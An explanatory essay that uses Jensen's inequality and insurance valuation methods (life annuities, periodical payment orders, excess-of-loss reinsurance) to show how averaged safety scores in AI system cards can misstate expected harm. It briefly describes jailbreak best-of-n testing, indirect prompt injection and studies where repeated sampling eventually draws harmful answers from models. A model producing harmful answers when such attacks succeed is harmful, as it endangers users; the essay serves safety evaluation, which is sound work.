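# Non-linear expectations in insurance valuation and the averaging of AI safety scores

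## What an average safety score says about expected harm

Companies that build large language models publish a test report, or system card, with most major releases, and its safety results are mostly averages. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1, the overall "harmless response rate" is 94.67%. Anthropic sent the model single prompts that were harmful or clearly against the company's usage policy, covering 16 policy areas and seven languages, and measured the share of prompts where the response did not help with the harm. Every prompt counts equally, so a policy area's weight in the average depends on how many test prompts it has, regardless of how many real users ask about it or how much damage a bad answer would do.

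Actuaries calculate what an insurer or a pension fund must hold against payments whose size or date is not yet known. Replacing the unknown quantity with its average and calculating once usually gives the wrong result, because a value calculated from an average input differs from the average of the values. Pricing a pension over an average lifetime is the standard example. A reader of a system card can make the same mistake by calculating how much harm a model will do from its average rate of bad responses. That calculation is sometimes exactly right, but it can also be too high or too low by a large factor, and the reader cannot tell which from the average alone.

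### Two ways to weight a score

Anthropic ran the same test with the standing instructions that the model receives on claude.ai, the company's consumer site. There the harmless response rate was 99.53%. As failures, the two figures are 5.33% and 0.47%, a factor of eleven between two contexts in which people use one and the same model. Topics differ as well. Without the claude.ai instructions the rate was 99.90% on child safety and 99.30% on suicide and self-harm, so most failures lie elsewhere. Anthropic traces most of the shortfall against an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, to prompts about illegal substances. In one case Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose and then described in detail how to make injecting safer. Anthropic deliberately grades such answers as failures, and it ran the tests without the additional safeguards of its live products, so 5.33% is no forecast of what happens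 in use. (Fable 5.1 dates from September 2026. Its successor arrived in November with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).)

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports averages weighted in two different ways. For one set of tests, OpenAI chose conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". For a separate estimate, it simulated a deployment by sampling uniformly from past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, excluding multimodal conversations and users who do not share their data for model improvement. It had the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write a new final reply to each conversation, and an automatic grader labelled the results. From these, OpenAI expects about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns to violate its harassment policy. This estimate gives more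 weight to subjects that come up more often in real conversations.

The simulated deployment has the better weights for estimating total harm. But OpenAI acknowledges that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour, and when it checked the method against known GPT-5.5 traffic, the simulated rates were off by a median factor of 1.2. That error is small compared with those that come from using a correct average for the wrong purpose.

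### From failures to harm

The *expected value* of an uncertain quantity is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. For example, a 1% chance of losing $1,000 is an expected loss of $10. Expected harm is the same weighted average, calculated for amounts of harm instead of dollars.

Calculating expected harm from a test result requires some further quantities. The *failure rate* is the probability that a model gives a harmful output or takes a harmful action in one use. A use can be a prompt, a conversation or a task, as long as the unit stays the same throughout. A *subpopulation* is any part of what the average covers, such as a group of users, a set of prompts or a deployment context. Its *exposure* is the number of uses it accounts for. *Severity* is the amount of harm that one failure does. The *harm function* is the rule that converts a failure rate, or a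 number of failures, into an amount of harm.

The simplest harm function is multiplication. Suppose every failure adds the same amount of harm, s. A subpopulation that makes n₁ uses at failure rate p₁ can expect n₁p₁ failures, and so an amount of harm s·n₁p₁. Adding up over all subpopulations gives

expected harm = s × (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + …) = s × N × p̄,

where N is the total number of uses and p̄ is the average failure rate with each subpopulation weighted by its exposure. The separate rates have dropped out. However unevenly the failures fall, p̄ gives expected harm exactly, and it does so even if failures come in clusters, since expected values add up whether or not the events are independent. On OpenAI's forecast, a million turns will contain about 86 harassment violations. That number is the same if 86 people receive one each or if one person receives them all.

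Suppose a model has 1,000 users who each hold 50 conversations. Its failure rate is 10% for 100 of the users and 0 for the other 900, so the mean failure rate is 1%. The 100 users at risk hold 5,000 conversations in total and can expect 500 failures. Applying the mean rate to all 50,000 conversations also gives 500.

If the at-risk users are heavy users, with 150 conversations each, they can expect 1,500 failures in total. Applying the 1% average failure rate to all 60,000 conversations gives only 600. The estimate is too low because the average weights every user equally, while harm depends on conversations, and the at-risk users have a quarter of those. Weighting by conversations raises the mean failure rate to 2.5%, which gives the correct total of 1,500. If severity also differs between groups, the weights must account for that too. An evaluator who knows how many conversations each group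 has can correct this kind of average without changing the rest of the calculation.

### Jensen's inequality

No choice of exposure weights will help if harm is not proportional to the number of failures. If a user abandons a product after one bad answer, a second does the company no further harm. A patient may ignore false medical reassurance once or twice, then act on it the third time. In cases like these, the graph of harm against failures is a curve or a bent line, and the direction of the bend determines whether the average score overstates or understates expected harm.

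Dufresne, in *Two Notes on Financial Mathematics*, a text for actuarial students, defines the bend by means of a chord. A function f is *convex* if, for any two inputs x and y and any weight λ between 0 and 1,

f(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≤ λf(x) + (1 − λ)f(y).

A chord is a straight line joining two points on a function's graph. A function is *convex*, meaning it curves upward, if the graph between any two points never rises above their chord. It is *concave*, meaning it curves downward, if the graph between any two points never falls below their chord. A straight line is both.

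Jensen's inequality concerns an uncertain input Z. For a convex f,

f(E[Z]) ≤ E[f(Z)],

where E stands for expected value. E[Z] is the *mean input*, the average that goes into the calculation in place of the full range of values. What comes out, f(E[Z]), is the *plug-in value*. The right-hand side is the quantity one wanted, the average of the function's results. So with a convex harm function the plug-in value is too low, or at best equal, and with a concave one it is too high or equal.

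The proof is short for an input with two possible values. Let Z be x with probability λ and y with probability 1 − λ. The mean input is λx + (1 − λ)y, which lies between x and y. The plug-in value is the height of the curve at the mean input. Because the chord is a straight line, its height there is λf(x) + (1 − λ)f(y), which is the average of the two results. A convex curve does not rise above its chord, so the plug-in value is at most the average.

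When Z can take more than two values, there is no single chord, so the last of Dufresne's three proofs uses a line underneath the curve instead. Because the curve is convex, there is a straight line that meets it at the mean input, E[Z], and never rises above it. The line's average height over all values of Z is its height at E[Z], which is f(E[Z]). The curve is never below the line, so its average height, E[f(Z)], is at least f(E[Z]).

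Neither argument requires the curve to be smooth. Textbook proofs often do, because they use a second derivative, but many payments and harms start at a threshold, where the function has a corner and therefore no second derivative. Dufresne's example, of a kind common in insurance, is (x − c)⁺, the amount by which x exceeds a fixed level c, or zero if it does not. Harm from failures can follow the same pattern. Suppose a user tolerates two failures and each one after that does one unit of harm. If nine users in ten have no failures and the tenth has five, the mean is half a failure per user, which is below the threshold, so the plug-in value is zero. The average harm is 0.3 units per user, because the tenth user suffers three.

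The plug-in value differs from the average harm only if the harm function curves within the range of the inputs. Take the same threshold and suppose half the users have three failures and half have five. Their harms are one and three units, which average two. The plug-in value at the mean of four failures is also two, because both groups are on the same straight stretch of the function, past the corner. There is also no error if the input takes only one value, however sharply the function bends.

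For the square function, the error E[Z²] − (E[Z])² is the variance of Z, a standard measure of spread. Variance is never negative, so Dufresne recommends the square function as a way to remember which side of the inequality is larger. For the 90/10 split of users, the square of a user's failure rate is the probability that two given conversations of that user both go wrong, assuming that each fails independently at that user's rate. The plug-in value is 1% squared, or one in 10,000. The true figure is a tenth of 10% squared, or one in 1,000, so averaging the users first misses nine tenths of the double failures.

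### One mean, errors in both directions

In the case where all users hold 50 conversations, we still assume that each conversation fails independently at the user's own rate. The probability that an at-risk user has no failures is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so about 99.5% of at-risk users have at least one. Since at-risk users are a tenth of the total, about 9.95% of all users have at least one failure. The plug-in calculation applies a 1% failure rate to every user, which gives 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%. This is about four times the correct figure.

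Counting only users with three or more failures reverses the error. An at-risk user has five failures on average and an 88.8% chance of at least three, so 8.9% of all users have three or more. A user with a 1% failure rate has half a failure on average and only a 1.4% chance of three or more.

| Measured per user, over 50 conversations | Actual value | Plug-in value from the 1% mean |
|---|---|---|
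| Average number of failures | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share with at least 1 failure | 9.95% | 39.5% |
| Share with at least 2 failures | 9.7% | 8.9% |
| Share with at least 3 failures | 8.9% | 1.4% |
| Share with at least 5 failures | 5.7% | 0.015% |

Both columns have 50 failures per hundred users. The plug-in calculation spreads them over about 40 people, few of whom get more than one or two, but all 50 actually fall on ten people. The 1% mean therefore overstates the harm if harm means experiencing at least one failure, but understates it by a factor of more than six if harm begins with the third failure.

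The discrepancy also depends on how much people use the model. After one conversation, both calculations give 1% as the share of users who have met a failure. After ten conversations, 6.5% of users have met at least one failure, while the plug-in value is 9.6%. After 500, the figures are 10% and 99.3%. For the same model, the mean can therefore be good enough for occasional users but badly misleading for daily ones.

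System cards already include scores of the "at least one failure" type. For its tests with longer conversations, Anthropic reports the share in which the model behaved appropriately throughout, so a single lapse fails the conversation. On suicide and self-harm, without the claude.ai instructions, that share was 60%, with a margin of 14 points, compared with 99.30% for single prompts. Length alone hardly explains the gap, because at a failure rate of 0.7% per turn, a conversation would need about 73 turns to reach a 40% chance of a lapse. The simulated users also try to steer the model step by step towards a harmful outcome, which makes each turn harder than an isolated prompt.

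OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains both kinds of measure. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's training to refuse, OpenAI gives the attacker a budget of n attempts and counts a success for the model only if it withstands all of them. For indirect prompt injection, where hostile instructions sit inside material that the model reads while doing a task, OpenAI reports an average per query, which rose to 99.79% with Astra. If each scenario has its own fixed failure rate and attempts within it are independent, this average is consistent with anything from a 0.21% to a 19% chance, averaged over scenarios, that at least one of 100 attacks succeeds. The chance is 19% (1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰) only if all scenarios are equally hard to defend, and it is 0.21% if 0.21% of scenarios fail every time and the rest never fail.

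### Finding the direction of the error

The probability of at least one failure in n uses is concave in the failure rate p over the whole range from 0 to 1, so the plug-in value can be too high but never too low, whatever the subpopulations are. The probability of a failure in every one of n uses is pⁿ, which is convex over the whole range, so its plug-in value can be too low but never too high. For thresholds in between, the probability is convex at low failure rates and concave at high ones.

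The curve changes from convex to concave at a failure rate of (m − 1)/(n − 1), where n is the number of conversations and m is the number of failures at which harm begins. An extra failure in one conversation makes a difference only if exactly m − 1 of the other n − 1 conversations have failed, because it then brings the total to m. The slope of the curve is n times the probability of exactly m − 1 failures among those other conversations. This probability is largest when the failure rate is (m − 1)/(n − 1), so the slope increases up to that rate and decreases beyond it.

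With 50 conversations and a threshold of three failures, the curve changes from convex to concave at a failure rate of 2/49, or about 4.1%. If every subpopulation's rate is below 4.1%, the plug-in value is too low or exactly right. If every rate is above 4.1%, it is too high or exactly right. A mean of 1% does not guarantee that either condition holds. In the example, one group's rate is 0 and the other's is 10%, so Jensen's inequality does not determine the direction of the error. Finding it requires calculating the heights of the chord and the curve at the mean.

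When a tenth of users are at risk, the actual share of users with three or more failures is 8.9%, while the plug-in value is only 1.4%. If half of users are at risk instead, with the same rates, threshold and number of conversations, the mean failure rate rises to 5%, the actual share to 44.4% and the plug-in value to 45.9%, which is slightly too high. The two calculations agree when a little under half of users are at risk.

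## Insurance calculations that start from an average

One type of insurance claim can produce errors in both directions. Since April 2005, courts in England, Wales and Northern Ireland have been able to make an insurer pay part of an injury award in regular instalments instead of all at once, even if neither side consents. Payments under these periodical payment orders usually last for the rest of the injured person's life, and most orders cover the cost of care after a brain or spinal injury. *Information for actuaries valuing Periodical Payment Orders* (2017), a handbook by a working party of the UK's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, gives the example of a person injured at 22 and left with tetraplegia. The insurer pays about £3.6 million in lump sums and costs, plus £230,000 a year for life.

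The insurer has to set money aside without knowing how many payments there will be. The average claimant is 35 to 40 years old, some are children, and medical experts often disagree about how much the injury shortens the claimant's life. According to the working party, insurers building their first models for these claims generally took a life expectancy, which is a mean, from the medical evidence and used it as the length of the payments.

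The payments also rise every year, usually in line with carers' wages. The relevant interest rate is therefore a net rate, equal to the insurer's investment return minus the growth in carers' wages. This rate can be negative, and the working party mentions −0.5% as one that a claims department might adopt when investment returns are low.

### One claimant with two possible lifetimes

Suppose a claimant receives £100,000 at the end of each year, at today's wages, and will live for either exactly 10 or exactly 50 more years, with equal chance. The mean lifetime is 30 years. If money earns a net rate i, a payment of £1 in t years costs vᵗ today, where v = 1/(1 + i). A payment of £1 a year for n years then costs

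v + v² + … + vⁿ = (1 − vⁿ)/i.

Actuaries call a series of payments with a fixed end date an *annuity-certain*. A *life annuity* ends when the recipient dies.

At 3% interest, 30 years of payments cost £1.96 million. But the claimant will receive payments for either 10 years, which would cost £0.85 million, or 50 years, which would cost £2.57 million. The expected cost is the average of the two, £1.71 million. The plug-in value of £1.96 million is therefore £0.25 million, or 14%, too high.

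The difference arises because the insurer's possible saving, measured from the 30-year figure, is larger than its possible extra cost, and the two are equally likely. If the claimant dies after ten years, the insurer saves the payments for years 11 to 30, which are worth £1.11 million today. If the claimant lives for 50 years, the insurer must also make the payments for years 31 to 50. There are just as many of these, but they are worth only £0.61 million today because they fall later.

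At −0.5%, wages grow faster than investments, so the distant payments cost more. Years 31 to 50 now cost £2.45 million, compared with £2.22 million for years 11 to 30, so the plug-in value is too low.

| Net interest rate | Cost of 10 years | Cost of 50 years | Correct value | Plug-in value (30 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | £0.85m | £2.57m | £1.71m | £1.96m |
| 0% | £1.00m | £5.00m | £3.00m | £3.00m |
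| −0.5% | £1.03m | £5.70m | £3.36m | £3.25m |

The second derivative of the annuity function shows why the error changes sign. Let the number of years be any positive number t, and write δ for the natural logarithm of 1 + i, so that vᵗ = e^(−δt). Then

a(t) = (1 − vᵗ)/i,  a′(t) = (δ/i)vᵗ,  a″(t) = −(δ²/i)vᵗ.

Both δ² and vᵗ are positive, so a″ has the opposite sign to i. By Jensen's inequality, the plug-in value is therefore too high when interest is positive, because the function is concave, and too low when interest is negative, because it is convex. As i approaches zero, the function approaches the straight line a(t) = t, for which the mean lifetime gives the correct value.

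In *Suggested solutions to DHW textbook exercises*, Valdez gives the same proof for an annuity that pays continuously, where the second derivative is −δvᵗ, and concludes that a life annuity is "always cheaper" than an annuity-certain for the expected lifetime. This is true when interest is positive, as the exercise assumes, but that condition can fail for a claim that rises with wages.

### The life expectancy fallacy

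Actuaries knew the result for positive interest long before these orders existed. Olson (1975), in *On Some Actuarial Inequalities*, recalls a proof that uses only two kinds of average. The proof assigns a number to each person in a large group of the same age: v for those who die in the first year, v² for those who die in the second, and so on. The ordinary average of these numbers is the cost of a life insurance that pays £1 at the end of the year of death. Their geometric mean (the N-th root of their product, for N people) is v raised to the average number of years until payment, which is the cost of £1 paid on one fixed date. An ordinary average is larger than a geometric mean unless all the numbers are equal, so the life insurance costs more than its plug-in value. The inequality reverses for annuities, because (1 − vⁿ)/i falls as vⁿ rises.

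Olson thought the inequality could cause "monetary mischief" among laymen, and perhaps in the courts. In the discussion printed with the article, the actuary Harry Sarason calls the mistake the expectancy annuity fallacy and measures it on a 1971 mortality table for men. At age 65, with a life expectancy of 15.1 years and 5% interest, an annuity-certain for the life expectancy costs 10.9% more than the life annuity. At age 85 the excess is 17.6%. At age 5 it is only 1.5%, because few people die in the following decades, and by the time death rates rise, discounting has made the remaining payments almost worthless.

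Another discussant, Arnold Shapiro, compares annuities with life insurance on a different mortality table. For a 20-year-old at 4% interest, the plug-in value of an annuity is 3.6% too high, while life insurance is worth 21% more than its plug-in value. Both calculations use the same people, mean lifetime and interest rate. The insurance error is much larger as a percentage because the insurance is worth little when the payment is usually decades away.

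Olson also derives an approximate correction for the annuity. For £1 a year, paid continuously, it is

½ × δ × vᵉ × variance of the lifetime,

where e is the life expectancy. The claimant who lives for 10 or 50 years is always 20 years away from the mean, so the variance is 400. At 3% interest the correction comes to about £0.24 million, close to the actual error of £0.25 million. If the two possible lifetimes were 25 and 35 years, the variance would be only 25 and the error about £15,000. An insurer whose claimants all die within a few years of the average can safely use the average.

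### Reinsurance above a threshold

Insurers pass part of their large claims on to reinsurers. In an excess-of-loss contract, the reinsurer pays a *reinsurance layer*, which is the part of a loss above an *attachment point*, often up to a limit. For example, a reinsurer might agree to pay everything above £3.5 million for the claimant with two possible lifetimes. This example ignores discounting and the growth of payments.

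The claimant will receive either £1 million, all paid by the insurer, or £5 million, of which the reinsurer pays £1.5 million. The expected total is £3 million and the expected recovery is £0.75 million, so the insurer's expected share is £2.25 million. A calculation based on the mean lifetime of 30 years also gives a total of £3 million, because without discounting the total is proportional to the number of years. But it includes no recovery from the reinsurer, so it overstates the insurer's share at £3 million.

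The working party warns that a deterministic model, which uses a single fixed figure for each input, "will tend to understate the reinsurance recoveries" unless it includes a life table. If the assumed date of death falls just before the payments reach the threshold, the model shows no recovery, although the claimant may well live longer.

The plug-in value tends to be too low, but discounting can make it too high. Without discounting, a layer with no upper limit is a convex function of the lifetime, so the plug-in value can never be too high. Discounting at a positive rate makes the function concave above the attachment point. If a claimant is equally likely to live for 40 or 60 years, both long enough to reach the £3.5 million attachment point, the expected recovery at 3% interest is worth £0.39 million today, while the plug-in value at 50 years is £0.42 million. Most real contracts also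 raise the attachment point in line with an index, so the recovery depends as well on how much of the award is a lump sum and when each payment falls due.

A deductible on a household or commercial policy has the same effect as an attachment point. Wong, Chen and Dong, in *Uncertainty Modeling for Disaster Loss Estimation*, consider a building with an expected damage of 7% of its value and a deductible of 10%. If the loss is calculated from the expected damage, the owner bears the whole 7% because it is below the deductible. If it is calculated from the full distribution of damage, the owner bears 5.2% on average and the insurer 1.8%.

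### A formula for the missing recovery

*A closed-form approximation for deriving expected losses in excess loss life reinsurance* (Georgiopoulos, 2017) describes the same problem in commercial software for life insurers. Most of this software treats a death rate as a fixed proportion, so at a 1% rate exactly one person in every hundred dies. Georgiopoulos came across the consequences while working for a European insurer that had to report the value of its reinsurance.

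The article begins with an example in which 100 people are each insured for $1, the death rate is 1%, and a reinsurer pays total losses above $0.50. The expected loss is $1, so the software shows a recovery of $0.50. Once only 40 people are left, the expected loss is $0.40, so the software shows no recovery.

The correct value takes one line to work out. With N deaths the recovery is N − 0.5, except that with no deaths it is zero instead of −0.5. Each of the 40 people survives the year with probability 0.99, so

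expected recovery = 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ $0.23.

Georgiopoulos describes a small probability that five people die and trigger the contract. With these figures, one death is enough to trigger it, and the chance of at least one death is 33%. The software is also wrong for the original 100 people, whose expected recovery is $0.68.

For larger portfolios, with policies of different sizes and people of different ages, Georgiopoulos approximates the total loss by a normal distribution. If person i has cover Cᵢ and death probability qᵢ, and deaths are independent, the total has mean μ = ΣCᵢqᵢ and variance σ² = ΣCᵢ²qᵢ(1 − qᵢ). For a threshold K, the expected payment is

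(σ/√(2π)) × exp(−(K − μ)²/(2σ²)) − (K − μ) × P(Z ≥ (K − μ)/σ),

where Z has a standard normal distribution. If the mean loss is exactly at the threshold, the second term vanishes and the payment is about 0.4σ, while the plug-in value is zero. If σ is close to zero, the formula reduces to the plug-in value.

Georgiopoulos applies it to two reinsurance treaties, each covering 1,000 simulated lives, then repeats the calculation with death rates 15% higher. That increase is a standard test under Solvency II, the EU's rules for insurers. The plug-in values in the last column can be calculated from the means and thresholds.

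| | Mean loss | Standard deviation | Threshold | Expected payment | Plug-in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty 1 | 2,885 | 1,184 | 3,000 | 417 | 0 |
| Treaty 1, deaths up 15% | 3,318 | 1,269 | 3,000 | 681 | 318 |
| Treaty 2 | 3,617 | 1,445 | 2,000 | 1,712 | 1,617 |
| Treaty 2, deaths up 15% | 4,160 | 1,549 | 2,000 | 2,217 | 2,160 |

For Treaty 1, whose mean loss is just below the threshold, the plug-in value misses the entire payment. For Treaty 2 it misses only about 6%, because losses are usually well above the threshold, where the function is straight, and only the 13% chance of a loss below 2,000 causes the gap.

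The test with higher death rates shows a second error, in the opposite direction. When more people die, the insurer recovers more from its reinsurers, which reduces the capital it needs. The expected payments from the two treaties rise by 768 in total, but the plug-in values rise by 861. An insurer that used the mean losses would undervalue its reinsurance but overestimate how much extra protection it gives in a bad year. The plug-in calculation assumes that once the mean passes the threshold, the reinsurer pays every additional unit of loss. But some outcomes still fall below the threshold, and in those cases the insurer pays.

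The plug-in value can be wrong even when there are many policies. In another of Georgiopoulos's examples, 11,000 people are insured, the mean loss is 219.68 and the threshold is 220. The plug-in value is zero, but the formula gives 49.68. The total loss still varies a great deal because only about seven of the 11,000 are likely to die in the year.

In simulations, Georgiopoulos found that the formula needed up to 200 policies to become accurate. For the group of 40, it gives $0.20 instead of $0.23, which is still much closer than zero. It also assumes that deaths are independent, so Georgiopoulos advises against using it unadjusted where many people may die together.

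### Proportional shares and upper limits

None of this applies to the simplest form of reinsurance, in which the reinsurer pays a fixed share of every loss. If it pays 30% of the claimant's £1 million or £5 million, the expected recovery is £0.9 million, which is also 30% of the £3 million mean total. As Georgiopoulos notes, the only calculation needed is to multiply by the share. This corresponds to harm that is proportional to the number of failures. The total still has to be right. With 3% interest, the reinsurer's share is 30% of £1.71 million, and an insurer that takes 30% of £1.96 million carries the earlier error into the recovery.

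An upper limit has the opposite effect to an attachment point. The reinsurer pays nothing for losses below the attachment point, pays every pound of loss between that point and the limit, and pays nothing more above the limit. The payout function bends upward at the attachment point and downward at the limit, so the plug-in value can be too low or too high.

The Lloyd's Market Association's *Catastrophe Modelling Guidance for Non-Catastrophe Modellers* (2013) gives an example of one of these errors and, with a small change, the other. A model predicts nine years without losses and one year with a $100 million loss, so the mean loss is $10 million a year. A reinsurer covers $20 million of losses above an attachment point of $20 million. The mean loss is below the attachment point, so the plug-in value is zero. The correct figure is $2 million a year, because the reinsurer has a one-in-ten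 chance of paying the full $20 million.

If the attachment point drops to $5 million and the size of the layer stays at $20 million, the expected payment is still $2 million, because the bad year still exhausts the layer and the other nine years still cost nothing. But the mean loss of $10 million is now $5 million above the attachment point, so the plug-in value rises from zero to $5 million, two and a half times the correct figure. Without the upper limit, the reinsurer would expect to pay $9.5 million a year, and the plug-in value of $5 million would be too low again.

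### What actuaries do instead

For periodical payment orders, the usual remedy is a life table, which gives the probability of surviving to each future year. The actuary multiplies each year's payment by the probability that the claimant is alive to receive it, discounts the result and adds up the discounted amounts. For the claimant in the example, the payments for years 1 to 10 count in full and those for years 11 to 50 count half. At 3% interest, the total is £1.71 million, which is the correct value.

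The same table gives the correct recovery of £0.75 million. After 35 payments the claimant has received £3.5 million, so the reinsurer pays for years 36 to 50. These 15 payments are £100,000 each, and each has a probability of one half. The working party writes that an appropriate allowance for reinsurance is possible only with a mortality table. It adds that a life table has the practical advantage of setting no fixed end date for the payments, whereas an insurer that has reserved for exactly 30 years has to decide what to do if the claimant is still alive in year 31.

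Choosing the life table is harder than using it, because different tables can give the same life expectancy. The working party takes an 18-year-old whose injury has reduced life expectancy by five years, to 56 more years, and adjusts the ordinary death rates in three ways: multiplying them all by a constant, adding a constant to them, or using the rates of an older person. All three versions have the same life expectancy but place the deaths at different ages, and using an older person's rates shortens the longest possible lifetime by five years. The working party suggests testing reserves by changing the shape of the mortality curve while keeping life expectancy the same. If an insurer's result changes, it depends on more than the mean.

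A life table deals with one uncertain quantity. When inflation and investment returns are also uncertain, actuaries often use simulation. They draw one possible future at random, apply the contract terms to it, record the payment, and repeat this many thousands of times. Only then do they average the payments.

Models of storms and earthquakes follow the same order. *The Use of Catastrophe Model Results by Actuaries* (2024), a technical paper from Australia's Actuaries Institute, describes how the model first estimates the damage, then applies the terms of each insurance policy, and finally applies the reinsurance. Each step can add considerable uncertainty.

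A given wind speed can cause a range of damage to a building. Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology* describes how its platform for running catastrophe models accounts for this range. For each level of intensity, such as wind speed or flood depth, the model has a mean damage ratio, which is the expected share of a property's value lost, and a distribution around that mean. The software combines the probabilities of the different intensities with the probabilities of damage at each intensity. It draws random samples from the result, multiplies each one by the insured value, and then applies deductibles and limits to each sampled loss separately.

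The same storm can damage two identical houses on the same street very differently, and the damage distribution has to allow for that. *Understanding Uncertainty*, by the modelling company Verisk, explains that the company's charts usually show only the mean damage ratio, while the underlying model assigns some probability to no damage and to total destruction. A user who subtracted the deductible from the charted mean would repeat the error in the 7% damage example.

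Missing data can still introduce mean inputs. If an insurer does not know how a building is constructed, the model uses an estimate. The Lloyd's Market Association warns that the results then show no additional uncertainty, although the missing detail may determine whether a property has no loss or a total one.

### The valuation rules

EU insurance law requires insurers to work out the cash flows in each possible outcome before taking the average. Article 77 of the Solvency II directive, reproduced on the EU insurance supervisor's website (EIOPA's *Calculation of technical provisions*), defines the best estimate of an insurer's obligations as "the probability-weighted average of future cash-flows", discounted to the present. For the claimant with two possible lifetimes, that is £1.71 million. The definition does not cover the present value of payments over the average lifetime, which is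 a different quantity. Insurers must also calculate the best estimate before reinsurance and value the recoveries separately, so a recovery of zero remains visible. The UK regulator's version, the PRA Rulebook's *Best Estimate*, has the same wording. IFRS 17, the international accounting standard for insurance contracts, likewise starts from the expected value of future cash flows over the full range of possible outcomes.

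The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2014) sets more detailed rules. Insurers must take account of uncertainty in the timing, frequency and severity of claims, and of dependence between different causes of uncertainty. Under Article 34, they must examine whether the value depends only on the expected outcome or also on how far the actual outcome could differ from it. If it depends on both, they must use a method that reflects this. Insurers may therefore use a mean once they have checked that the payment is proportional to the uncertain quantity.

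Article 35 covers when a company may treat different policies as one group, a question closer to the averaging of safety scores. Life insurers must normally project the payments for each policy separately. If that would be an undue burden, they may group policies, provided that the risks in a group do not differ significantly and the grouping does not misrepresent them. The grouped calculation must also be likely to give approximately the same result as separate ones. The European Commission thus judges an average by the error it causes in the final value. A group of two policies with very different risks could fail this test even if it passed one based on their combined mean.

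### How much the mean can determine

Once the contract and the probabilities are fixed, these calculations leave no room for dispute. Whoever accepts that the claimant lives for 10 or 50 years with equal chance, and that the reinsurer pays everything above £3.5 million, has to accept an expected recovery of £0.75 million. No data from real claims could show otherwise. (Georgiopoulos's normal approximation is the exception, but simulation can measure its error.)

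The example is also extreme. If the insurer knows only that the claimant will live for between 10 and 50 years, with a mean of 30, the expected undiscounted recovery is between zero and £0.75 million, and the expected value of the payments at 3% interest is between £1.71 million and £1.96 million. One end of each range applies if the claimant is certain to live for 30 years, and the other applies if all the probability is on the shortest and longest lifetimes, as in the example, so that the average lies on the chord between the values at those two lifetimes. An evaluator who knows a model's mean, lowest and highest failure rates can put limits on expected harm in the same way if the harm function is convex or concave over the whole range.

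To narrow the range, an insurer needs evidence about how lifetimes are distributed, but little was available for periodical payment orders in 2017. The working party knew of no published life table for people with these injuries. Most expert opinions on individual claimants came from negotiations over lump sums, in which the claimant's side gains from a long life expectancy and the insurer's side from a short one. In the two-lifetime example, each percentage point added to the probability of the longer life raises the expected recovery by £15,000. If one side's expert puts that probability at 40% and the other's at 60%, their estimates of the expected recovery are £0.6 million and £0.9 million.

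## Experiments that put the same prompt to a model many times

An insurer can observe each claimant's life only once, so it infers the spread of lifetimes from other people. Evaluators of language models have an easier task because they can give a model the same prompt thousands of times. Models usually choose each *token* (a word or part of a word) at random, with some tokens more likely than others, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. The share of attempts that produce harmful answers estimates the prompt's failure rate. With a rate for every prompt, an evaluator can use the whole distribution of failure rates instead of its mean.

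### Ten thousand answers to each query

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) took 313 harmful queries from the public test set StrongREJECT and put them unchanged to five models that anyone can download. They collected 10,000 answers per query at a temperature of 1, which does not alter the model's probabilities. For comparison, they also collected one *greedy* answer per query, in which the model always picks the most probable token. A small language model trained as a judge scored the answers from 0 to 1, and they counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

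| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The share of queries on which Llama-3.1-8B failed rose from 1.6% (five of 313) to 74.0% (about 230). Part of the increase may come from the switch from greedy to randomly sampled answers, but for every model the share also grew steadily with the number of answers. With few answers per query, Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but beyond about 1,000 answers it failed on more.

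The failure rates must differ greatly from query to query, with a few queries failing often and most failing extremely rarely or never. In a separate test on 100 of the queries, Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to 5% of them within 100 attempts. If all queries had the same failure rate, that rate would be about 0.05%, and 99.4% of queries would fail within 10,000 attempts, but the measured share is 27.1%. Even if only one of the 100 queries had failed, the same calculation would give 63%, so chance in the choice of those queries cannot explain the gap.

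### A distribution of failure rates

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use a Beta distribution, a standard choice for an unknown probability, to describe how failure rates vary across queries. Its density at failure rate p is proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1), where α and β are positive parameters, and its mean is α/(α + β). If α is below 1, many queries have failure rates close to zero.

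A query with failure rate p survives N independent attempts without a failure with probability (1 − p)^N. The average of this over the Beta distribution is

∫ (1 − p)^N × p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1) dp / B(α, β) = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β),

with the integral running from 0 to 1. B(α, β) is the Beta function, which is the integral of p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1) over the same range. The N attempts only add N to the exponent of (1 − p), so the result is another Beta function, with β + N in place of β. The expected share of queries that fail at least once is therefore

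1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β).

The ratio of the two Beta functions also equals a product of N simple fractions:

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1).

Each fraction is the probability that the next attempt does not fail, given that no earlier attempt on the same query has. In one simulation, Feng and colleagues set α to 0.4 and β to 4. The first fraction is then 4/4.4, which corresponds to the mean failure rate of 9.1%. After 100 attempts without a failure, the next fraction is 104/104.4, so the chance of failure on the next attempt is 0.38%. The chance falls because most queries with high failure rates have already failed by then. The plug-in calculation, 1 − (1 − 0.091)^N, applies 9.1% to every attempt.

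| Attempts per query | Share of queries that fail at least once | Plug-in value from the 9.1% mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 40.7% | 61.4% |
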